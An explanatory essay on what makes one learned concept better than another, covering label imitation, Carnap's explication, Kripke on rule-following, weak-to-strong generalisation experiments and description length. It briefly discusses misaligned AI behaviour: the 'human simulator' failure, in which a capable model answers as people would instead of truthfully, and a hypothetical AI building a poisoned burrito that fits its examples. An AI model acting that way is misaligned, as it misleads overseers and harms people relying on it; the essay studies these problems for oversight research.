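# Normative criteria for learned concepts, beyond imitating human judgement

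## What is a learned concept, and what could make one better than another?

A learned concept is a system's way of sorting or summarising inputs, acquired from data. A spam filter has one for separating spam from other messages. A language model has one if its internal activity differs consistently between sentences about ambition and sentences about other things. Engineers usually teach such concepts by label imitation, in which people label a few thousand examples and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. If the labellers make a systematic error, meaning they err in the same direction on the same kind of case, the system learns that error, and collecting more labels from them won't correct it.

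A normative criterion for concepts is a standard for which concept a learner should use, rather than a description of which one people do use. Researchers have proposed several. A learner might prefer the concept that has the shortest description, the one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions, the one that fits best with the learner's existing knowledge, or the one on which different learners converge. Whether any of these criteria is adequate depends on what "concept" and "better" mean, and each word has several meanings.

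Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* entry gives three main options: a representation in the mind, an ability, or a kind of abstract object that philosophers call a sense. For machines, the ability view is the most practical because anyone can test it from outside. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks tend to want more than that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, and adds that it need not have a natural description in human terms. If so, a network may have some concepts with no human counterpart to compare them with.

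### A rule that sorts inputs

Suppose people label 1,000 mushrooms and call a mushroom poisonous exactly when it is red.

| Colour | Contains the toxin | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 400 | Poisonous |
| Brown | Yes | 100 | Not poisonous |
| Brown | No | 500 | Not poisonous |

So 900 labels are right, and the other 100 wrongly mark toxic brown mushrooms as safe. The two candidate concepts are "red" and "contains the toxin". The learner can measure both properties, so the only open question is which one it should use.

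In its simplest form, a learned concept is a rule of this kind: a function that takes an input and returns yes or no. A classifier is a system that computes such a function, and a label is the answer that somebody has attached to an example. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats concepts formally as functions and compares a concept c with a unit f inside a network by the share of inputs on which they agree:

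sim(f, c) = (number of inputs x with f(x) = c(x)) / (number of inputs)

The same measure works for any two rules. "Red" and "contains the toxin" agree on 900 of 1,000 mushrooms, so their similarity is 0.9. "Red" and the labels agree on all 1,000.

Most classifiers return a probability instead of a yes or no, and the training loss measures how far those probabilities are from the labels. A common choice is cross-entropy, which gives each example a loss of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the label. The loss is 0.15 bits when that probability is 0.9, 1 bit when it is 0.5, and 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. Training changes the classifier's internal settings in small steps to reduce the average loss, which depends only on the labels and the classifier's outputs.

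### A feature that a probe can read

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. These activations can represent a concept that the network never outputs. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" for a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with it. Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits among the things called features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for directions instead.

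Researchers usually find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations. A linear probe has weights v and an offset b. Given activations z, it classifies the concept as present when z·v + b is above zero.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built a probe for ambition in this way. They had a language model write pairs of short passages with the same structure, one showing ambition and one not. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. They fed 11,854 such examples to the model Llama-3-8B and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations. The probes scored well above chance at every layer except the first, where the activations depend only on the last word fragment. Checking that many labels by hand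 was impractical, so the researchers had the language model that wrote the passages label them too, under separate instructions. They had refined these instructions until the model's labels matched human annotators' on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. The probe therefore learned the annotators' concept of ambition indirectly, through the language model's labels.

People can easily overstate what a successful probe establishes. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that a concept may be readable from a layer even if the network never uses it for its predictions. The probe may also have found something other than the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on the activations of an image classifier. They then collected images without horses that the horse probe had mistaken for horses,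 and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. Across all 148 concepts, probes trained this way still scored 74% on average at detecting the real object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned was presumably to detect things that often appear alongside the object. The same confusion could arise in the mushroom example, where a probe that everyone believes detects "toxic" but that actually detects "red" would be right nine times in ten.

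### A latent variable in a model of the world

The third form of concept is a latent variable, a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model posits to explain patterns in the observations. A mushroom's toxin is a latent variable for someone who can see only the mushroom's colour and later falls ill, but a learner with a chemical test can measure it.

Saying what it means to "explain a pattern" takes a little information theory. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average number of bits needed to record its value:

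H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Half of the mushrooms contain the toxin, so recording whether a given one does takes 1 bit. Recording whether it is red takes slightly less, 0.97 bits, because 400 are red and 600 are brown, which makes brown the better guess.

Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average number of bits still needed to specify Y once one knows X. Suppose X is a mushroom's colour and Y is whether it contains the toxin. A red mushroom leaves no uncertainty about the toxin. A brown one has a one-in-six chance of containing it, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Since 60% of the mushrooms are brown, the average is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits. Colour therefore removes 0.61 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so it is a good but incomplete clue.

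Two quantities X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if learning X tells someone who already knows Z nothing more about Y. In symbols, H(Y|X, Z) = H(Y|Z). For example, someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin twice. Before the first toss, the chance that the second will be heads is 50%. After a first toss of heads, it is 82%, because the first result is evidence about which coin was chosen. For an onlooker who knows which coin it is, the chance stays at 90% or 10% whatever the first result. The identity of the coin is a latent variable that explains the correlation between the tosses, in the sense that the tosses are no longer correlated once the coin is known.

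Everyday categories often work like the coin. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries* describes an imaginary factory where workers sort furry blue egg-shaped objects, "bleggs", from smooth red cubes, "rubes". About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, and the rest contain palladium, the metal usually found in rubes. Almost all bleggs glow in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow about as often as the others. So metal and glow are independent given that the object is a blegg, just as the two tosses are independent given the coin.

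Now a worker finds a blegg with palladium inside. If the purpose of sorting is to separate the metals, it should go in the rube bin. But anyone who wants to guess whether it glows should still treat it as a blegg. The essay concludes that "is it a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions, and that without an underlying question, nobody would have reason to care whether something is a blegg.

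### Three meanings of "better"

We can study how people use a concept or ask how they ought to use it. For example, people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, but this gives a botanist no reason to classify fruit differently. We could accurately describe the mushroom labellers as applying "poisonous" to red mushrooms, but their practice would still be dangerous. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, contrasts the questions "What is X?" and "What should X be?", and holds that the second matters more. Conceptual engineering is the work of answering the second question by designing concepts, putting them to use and evaluating them.

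Even describing how a concept is already used can be difficult, because the stated rule and the practice may differ. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, gives an example from her son's school, where pupils who arrived after the 8:25 bell were officially tardy. His teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet on Wednesdays until after the first period, so in practice no one in that class was tardy on Wednesdays. Haslanger calls the explicit, public concept the manifest concept and the one people apply in practice the operative concept. A classifier trained on that teacher's sheets would learn the Wednesday exception. Whether that is a flaw depends on which concept the classifier was meant to learn, and choosing between them does not settle what the school should count as tardy.

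As for what "should" means here, at least three things can make one concept better than another.

One learned concept may be better than another because it lies closer to the property that people were trying to name. Speakers used "water" and "gold" long before chemists and physicists discovered that they had been talking about H₂O and the element with atomic number 79. Haslanger explains that this approach starts from clear cases and investigates what they have in common, treating intuitions about when the word applies as secondary. But clear cases can share more than one property. All 400 mushrooms that the labellers call poisonous are both red and toxic, so something besides the cases has to decide between the two properties. Perhaps the labellers would take back their judgement that a brown mushroom is not poisonous after seeing somebody fall ill from it. That would be good evidence that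 they had meant the toxin all along, but studying the mushrooms alone could not provide it, because it is evidence about the labellers.

A concept may also be more useful for prediction and action. "Contains the toxin" is more useful for deciding what to eat, while "red" is more useful for spotting mushrooms from across a field. As with the bleggs, usefulness depends on the question, but once the question is fixed, the facts, not taste, determine which concept answers it better. Usefulness is also related to brevity, because, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) observe in *Why We Care About Understanding*, one need not separately store what one can predict.

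A concept may also be ethically better. Haslanger defines race and gender by social position within systems of privilege and subordination, because people who seek justice need categories that describe those systems and their effects. She accepts that nobody in a just society would fall under these categories. She starts from a legitimate purpose and asks which concept would serve it, so evidence that the concept predicts well would not persuade a critic who rejects that purpose. Nor does accurate prediction make a concept ethical, since a lender could group applicants in a way that forecasts defaults very accurately and still wrongs them.

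### Carnap's four requirements

The best-known early list of criteria for replacing a concept comes from Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, who set it out most fully in 1950. He called the procedure explication. One first clarifies an inexact concept informally, using examples of where it does and does not apply, and then introduces a new concept with explicit rules for its use. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, recounts Carnap's standard example. The everyday concept "fish" once included whales. It serves fishmongers well, but biologists replaced it with one that Carnap called "piscis", roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales.

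Carnap set four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in the relevant contexts. It should be more exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many laws or generalisations. It should also be simple, but simplicity matters only when choosing between concepts that meet the other three criteria.

Of these four requirements, only similarity concerns agreement with existing use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, similarity keeps the new concept relevant to what people wanted clarified, while the other three ensure that it is a worthwhile improvement. Carnap allowed "considerable differences" from existing use, even in cases that had seemed perfectly clear, such as the whales.

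In the mushroom example, similarity favours "red", which matches the labellers' use in every case, while "contains the toxin" matches it in 900 cases and differs in 100. Exactness and simplicity hardly separate the two, given that the learner can measure both properties. Fruitfulness favours "contains the toxin", at least for anyone interested in illness, because it supports better generalisations. The choice therefore depends on how to weigh those generalisations against the 100 disagreements, and Carnap gave no rule for doing so. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and Brun stresses that an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, only more or less adequate ones, which we judge by their intended role in a theory. That standard seems enough to favour the toxin here, since hardly anybody would defend the labellers' verdict on the brown mushrooms once they knew what the labels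 were for.

The hard cases are those where the new concept is even less similar to the old one. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept this way changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so losing them is no loss. That reply is fair for some philosophical puzzles, but it is much less comforting to someone who asked a machine for a detector of poisonous mushrooms and received an exact, fruitful and simple concept of something else. When a learner arrives at a concept that replaces nothing, which Chalmers would call de novo engineering, there is no earlier use for it to resemble, so we can assess it only by its exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

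## Why does training on human labels not yield better concepts by itself?

Training a classifier to imitate human labels helps with only one of Carnap's four requirements, similarity to existing use. A classifier that fully minimises its training loss reproduces the labellers' answers, including their mistakes.

### What minimises the training loss

Let p(y|x) be the share of labellers who give label y to input x, and let q(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Under cross-entropy each label costs −log₂ q bits, so the expected loss on input x is

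L(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ q(y|x)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Adding and subtracting Σ p log₂ p splits this into two parts:

L(x) = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The first sum is the entropy of the labels for that input, which measures how much the labellers disagree. It does not contain q, so nothing the classifier does can change it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaging over all inputs gives

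expected loss = H(Y|X) + average divergence of the classifier from the labellers

The divergence is never negative. For every positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0, and the divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, converted to bits. It is zero only when q equals p for every label. If 70% of labellers call an input poisonous, the classifier minimizes its loss by outputting 0.7, whether or not the input is poisonous. Squared error, another common loss, has the same property because the average label minimizes it.

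The mushroom labellers always gave the same label to the same kind of mushroom, so H(Y|X) is zero and the loss equals the divergence. We can compare two classifiers that each give 99% probability to their own answer, one based on colour and the other on the toxin.

| Rule | Labels matched | Right about the toxin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1,000 | 900 | 0.01 bits |
| Contains the toxin | 900 | 1,000 | 0.68 bits |

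Each of the 100 brown toxic mushrooms adds 6.6 bits to the toxin classifier's loss. Lowering its confidence reduces the loss. If it gives "poisonous" 80% probability when the toxin is present and none when it is absent, its average loss falls to 0.36 bits per mushroom, the lowest possible for a classifier that uses the toxin alone. Training therefore selects "red". Collecting 10,000 labels of the same kind would only widen the gap in total loss between the two rules, from about 660 bits to about 6,600.

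The algebra describes the minimum of the loss, which a real classifier may not reach. The classifier may be unable to represent the labellers' rule, there may be too few labels to learn it from, or training may stop early. Engineers usually regard these as defects, but they can also keep a classifier from learning its labellers' mistakes.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose a different group of labellers knows about the toxin but writes down the wrong answer for a random 10% of mushrooms. Their labels are also right about 900 times in 1,000. But toxic mushrooms, red or brown, now get the label "poisonous" 90% of the time, and harmless ones get it 10% of the time. The classifier with the lowest loss outputs 0.9 for the toxic mushrooms and 0.1 for the harmless ones. Anyone who treats an output above 0.5 as "poisonous" will classify all 1,000 mushrooms correctly.

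Extra labels help here too. With three independent labels per mushroom, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five it is wrong 0.9% of the time. But the original labellers go by colour, so their majority is wrong about the same 100 mushrooms however many of them vote. For extra labels to correct the errors, fewer than half of the labels must be wrong for each kind of input, and a low overall error rate does not guarantee this. The original labellers are wrong about only 10% of all mushrooms, but about every brown toxic one.

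Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this contrast in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a machine in place of human labellers. They trained a weak labeller that could use only some components of a language model's activations on a set of science questions. The student, a classifier trained on the weak labeller's labels, could use all the components, so it could reproduce every mistake. It was hardly more accurate than the labeller. The researchers then took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the weak labeller's accuracy. Students trained on these became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a related test on several benchmarks, the researchers put all the errors on the longest questions, and the students learned that pattern much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes.

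So whether training improves on the labels depends on the pattern of the errors, and we cannot tell that pattern from the labels alone. The mushroom labels could equally have come from people who meant the toxin and made 100 mistakes or from people who meant the colour and made none. Agreement among many labellers does not settle which, because people who share a mistake also agree.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of this point for labellers who answer with numbers. Each labeller's answer is the truth f plus that labeller's own error e. If the truth were instead f + h and every labeller's error were e − h, all the answers would be the same, so no number of answers can distinguish the two cases. Comparing the labellers shows how their errors differ, but not what error they share. A few answers known to be correct would help a great deal. In the mushroom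 example, a single answer from outside the existing labels might be enough, if it concerned a brown toxic mushroom and came from someone who knew what the labels were for.

### Cases that nobody labelled

Labels can also be entirely correct without determining which concept a classifier should learn, because the loss covers only the inputs people labelled. None of the 1,000 mushrooms is both red and harmless, so the rules "red" and "red and toxic" match every label and have the same loss, but they disagree about any harmless red mushroom the classifier sees later. Every finite set of examples fits competing rules like these. The best-known case is Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green before some date and blue afterwards.

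A 2015 forum post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, raised the concern that huge sets of labelled examples, used to teach a system human values, would end up specifying "stuff that humans can be convinced is good" instead of what is good. The post argued that people learn concepts from far fewer examples because they already understand a lot about the world, and that a machine might do the same. It would first learn its own description of the world from unlabelled data, then treat concepts as clusters within that description and use a handful of labelled examples to pick out the right cluster. It would also store the examples so that it could identify the cluster again whenever its understanding improved.

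One commenter replied with the example of an AI with superhuman engineering ability that has to make a burrito. Its designers show it millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of unacceptable burritos and things that are not burritos, and ask it to build something more like the first group than the second. A burrito containing a tiny self-replicating robot or a new poison would count as good, because it resembles the good burritos in every other respect and none of the bad examples contains such a robot or poison. The commenter's explanation was that all the examples, good and bad, come from the small set of things that people and natural processes can already build. The AI can build many things outside that set, and the examples do not vary in the ways that set those things apart.

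The post's author thought that learning good features from unlabelled data was close to the right remedy, but doubted that even a superintelligence would learn a feature for "safe for humans to eat" from a million detailed scans of burritos. The author would trust it more if it had also observed people eating burritos and what happened to them afterwards. Those observations seem to me to be what the examples lacked, and collecting them is different from adding more labels. If people label burritos by looking at them, they will label the poisoned one as good, so asking them about the new case would turn a gap in the labels into a systematic error.

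### What people would say and what they ought to say

Someone might object that a concept is nothing more than what people would say about every possible case, including cases they never label. A perfect imitator of people's answers would then have the concept perfectly. Saul Kripke argued against a view of this sort in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein.

His example is addition. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers "125". A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The answer should then have been 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks which fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition.

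One candidate is the person's disposition to say "125" if asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out three objections to that answer. First, a person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so they fit any function that differs from addition only for such numbers. Second, dispositions cannot explain why systematic errors count as errors. If someone regularly forgets to carry a digit, some odd function matches all of their answers, and a theory that defines meaning by dispositions implies that they meant that function and computed it perfectly. By the same reasoning, the mushroom labellers meant "red" and made no mistakes. Third, Kripke held that the relation between meaning something and using a word is "normative, not descriptive". If a person meant addition, they should answer 125, whether or not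 they will.

A standard reply denies that meaning is normative in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists Jerry Fodor, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi among the critics. Such critics hold that the meaning of "green" divides uses of the word into correct and incorrect ones but does not oblige anybody to use it correctly. A liar who calls a red car green has applied the word incorrectly and perhaps wronged someone, but has not broken a duty that comes from the word's meaning. Kripke may not have disagreed much, since he told a seminar in 2021 that he meant only a hypothetical "ought", one that depends on what a person is trying to do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

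This reply answers only the third objection. Defenders of the reply still distinguish correct uses from incorrect ones, so a theory of dispositions has to explain how people can be disposed to get things wrong. The usual attempt appeals to what people would say under ideal conditions. Ideal mushroom labellers would have a laboratory, plenty of time and a clear idea of what the labels were for, and they would probably label by the toxin. I find this plausible, but it does not justify label imitation, because training data record what people said under ordinary conditions. Deciding which conditions are ideal also requires knowing what causes people to make mistakes, and that requires some standard of correctness besides their answers.

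### Students that outperform their teachers

Experiments with language models seem to contradict much of this. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and they studied the question by letting a small model supervise a large one. Both models had already gone through pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text before anyone trains it for a particular task. The researchers trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for some task and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and called its performance the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

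PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student's PGR is 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one image experiment, the 2012 classifier AlexNet labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A newer vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42.

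The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was near 0 with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. The results were worst for reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. PGR there was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Burns and colleagues named the effect weak-to-strong generalisation.

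They also added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, making the student imitate its labels less in this way raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

This is consistent with the algebra. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Any gain must come from the student's failure to minimize its loss fully, and since 2023 researchers have worked out several ways this can help.

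### Mistakes that a student cannot copy

Suppose a student can measure the toxin in a mushroom but not its colour. It trains with squared error on the original labels, coded as 1 for "poisonous" and 0 for "not poisonous". Of the 500 toxic mushrooms, 400 have the label 1, so the student's best output is 0.8 for a toxic mushroom and 0 for a harmless one. Reading outputs above one half as "poisonous" classifies all 1,000 mushrooms correctly, although only 900 of the labels were correct.

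The average squared errors show where the improvement comes from. The labels differ from the truth by 0.10, the student differs from the labels by 0.08, and the student differs from the truth by 0.02:

error of the labels (0.10) = misfit of student to labels (0.08) + error of the student (0.02)

This is Pythagoras's theorem applied to functions. It holds when the student finds the closest match to the labels among the functions it can represent, and the truth is one of those functions. Li and Cai credit the result to Moses Charikar and colleagues (2024). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) extended the link between gain and misfit to other losses and a wider range of students. They also found that a gain is more likely when the student comes close to an average over possible versions of its teacher. Averaging removes random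 mistakes, which vary from one version to another, but keeps the mistakes that the versions share.

The same equation implies that a student that fits its labels perfectly does not improve on them. A student that detected colour, either alone or with the other property, would fit the mushroom labels perfectly and be wrong about 100 mushrooms. The earlier student did better only because it happened not to detect colour, which the labellers had wrongly relied on.

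A student's poor fit to its teacher can also do harm. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same teachers, the same student and identical unlabelled data. In the first world, a student trained on one teacher's answers has an average squared error of 4.25, compared with the teacher's 3.25. In the second, the student's error is 8.25, compared with the teacher's 11.25. In both worlds the student drops a component of the teacher's answers that it cannot represent, but that component is right in the first world and wrong in the second. Without some correct labels, nobody could tell which world they were in.

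Limited training can have a similar effect to limited features. Burns and colleagues often found that when a much larger student trained on a weak teacher's labels, its accuracy rose and then fell well before it had gone through the data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives the same rise and fall mathematically for a small image-processing network with plenty of data. The network corrects some of its teacher's labels early in training, and further training can undo the improvement. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) attributes the problem to the student's strength, which lets it fit wrong labels as well as right ones. The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations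 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly support starting with a good teacher and not training for too long.

A student can outperform its teacher without being larger or stopping training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyse a teacher and a student that use the same kind of linear regression and both train to completion. The student does better than the teacher only when the number of labels it receives falls within a certain range, or in some cases within one of two ranges. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. They point out that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real language models, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain.

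### Knowledge that a student already has

The language models in these experiments had also learned a great deal from pretraining before they were trained on the teacher's labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive stages of pretraining, and trained each one on a much smaller model's labels of which chatbot answers were more helpful or more harmless. The gain was essentially absent for roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots, then emerged as pretraining went on and later levelled off. Snapshots gained more when a linear probe could read the correct answer from their activations, and in one set of experiments the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the results.

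Yao and colleagues model the right concept as a direction in a space with d dimensions. A random direction overlaps with the right one by only about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. For the difficult concepts they consider, a student that starts from a random direction makes no progress, even with correct labels. Pretraining provides a better starting direction. Training on a teacher's weak labels then moves the student closer to the right direction until the teacher's systematic bias stops it. The bound on the remaining squared error grows with the square of that bias. When they continued training for much longer in simulations, the student slowly drifted back towards the teacher's errors.

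Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because some students gain without it. Zeinalpour and Najafi's students had no pretraining, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found large gains in networks with random features. When training stopped at a suitable time, the student's error was proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and limit their claim to language models.

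If a pretrained student already has something close to the right concept, the labels may only need to indicate which of its concepts to use. Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a result of this kind in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student starts with a small subspace that contains the right direction, but not with the direction itself. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of this subspace, not the size of the whole space. However, the weak model's errors limit the accuracy that the result guarantees.

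The experiments in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) let us separate what the labels added from what the student could do without them. The teacher, OLMo2-1B, averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% |
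| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% |

By Burns and colleagues' measure, the 7B student recovered 85% of the gap between its teacher and its ceiling. But it was already 22 points ahead of the teacher before it was trained on any labels, and the labels added only 4.2 points. They added 0.9 points for the 13B student. The 1B student was the same model as its teacher, and training on its own answers improved it almost as much as training on correct ones. Those answers can hardly have given the model new information, so the training presumably helped it use information it already had, for example by adapting it to the question format.

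Labels can also contribute information. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. Its experiments, with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, suggest that the two models have complementary knowledge, which the trained student can combine.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also closed most of the remaining gap. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether each of the teacher's labels was correct, and kept only the labels with the highest predicted reliability. With this filter, the 7B student reached 73.7%, practically the same as with correct labels. However, the method still relied on correct answers from outside, because they had trained the filter on correct labels for a different set of questions. The filter also became less reliable when the task format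 changed.

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a similar result on a larger scale, using AI agents to work on the problem. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and had reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. Many of the agents' methods relied on signals inside the student. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations for a direction along which its answers were consistent, and gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with it. Such a direction does not indicate which end means "better", so the method chose the end that matched most of the weak labels. That choice required only one bit of information from the labels, though they also influenced the later training.

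The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from those labels. People supervising a more capable model would not have such scores. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attributed this to weak signals from the model and suspected that a better way of questioning it might have produced stronger ones.

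Even a student that has the right concept may copy its teacher if copying is easy enough. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding to every prompt a sentence that presented the weak model's answer as somebody's opinion. The students were still pretrained and the labels were just as accurate, but the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term in the loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. But those mistakes came from small language models, and pretraining had not taught the students to predict them. Pretraining on human writing does teach a model to predict what people say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warned that their results might be too optimistic about human labellers, since a capable model could learn to answer as a person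 would, a failure that alignment researchers call the human simulator.

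## Is the concept with the shortest description the better one?

A learner that prefers short descriptions can choose between concepts without consulting the labellers. Information theory makes the old advice to prefer simple hypotheses precise by measuring the length of a description in bits. Whether the concept with the shortest description is better depends on which data the learner describes and on the language it uses to describe them.

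### Weighing rules by their length

Suppose every rule has a description written in 0s and 1s, and no description is the beginning of another. A simplicity prior gives a rule with an L-bit description the weight 2^−L before the learner has seen any data. A 10-bit rule gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit rule about one in a million. The weights of all the rules add up to at most 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. At most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, so no language makes every rule simple.

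Once data arrive, Bayes' theorem multiplies each rule's weight by the probability that the rule gives to the data. Taking −log₂ of the product turns it into a sum:

L(rule) + L(data given rule)

The second term is −log₂ P(data | rule). The rule with the highest weight is therefore the one for which the two terms have the smallest sum. We can think of this sum as the length of a two-part message, in which the sender describes a rule and then whatever the rule doesn't determine about the data, so that the receiver can reconstruct the data exactly. A crude rule makes the first part short and the second part long, while a rule full of special cases does the opposite. The principle of minimum description length, or MDL, is to choose the rule with the shortest total.

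There is a standard argument for expecting short rules to predict well. A rule that is wrong in a share ε of cases has a chance of less than e^(−εn) of fitting n randomly drawn examples by luck. Some rule among a huge number of long ones will probably be lucky, but there are few short ones. Yang and colleagues add up these chances over all rules, allowing each rule a share of the total risk δ in proportion to its weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortest rule that fits all n examples satisfies

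error rate ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

If the shortest rule that fits 1,000 mushrooms takes 20 bits, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong about at most 1.7% of mushrooms from the same source. However, "wrong" here means disagreeing with whoever supplied the answers, so for a rule learned from human labels, the guarantee only limits how often the rule will disagree with the labellers.

### Compressing labels and compressing illness

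In the mushroom example, let the receiver already know the colour and toxin content of all 1,000 mushrooms. The sender wants to transmit the labels. Without a rule, specifying which 400 mushrooms have the label "poisonous" takes about 966 bits. The rule "red" gets every label right, so nothing remains to be sent. The rule "contains the toxin" gets 100 labels wrong, and the sender has to identify them. The number of ways to pick 100 mushrooms from 1,000 is C(1000, 100), so the list of exceptions costs

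log₂ C(1000, 100) ≈ 464 bits

Each rule uses a single measured property, so the two rules themselves have descriptions of similar length. The choice between them therefore depends on the 464 bits, which correspond to odds of 2^464 to 1 in favour of "red".

If we replaced the labels with a record of which mushrooms make people ill, and the toxin always caused illness and nothing else did, the ranking of the rules would reverse.

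| Data to transmit | Exceptions to "red" | Exceptions to "contains the toxin" |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0 bits | 464 bits |
| Who falls ill | 464 bits | 0 bits |

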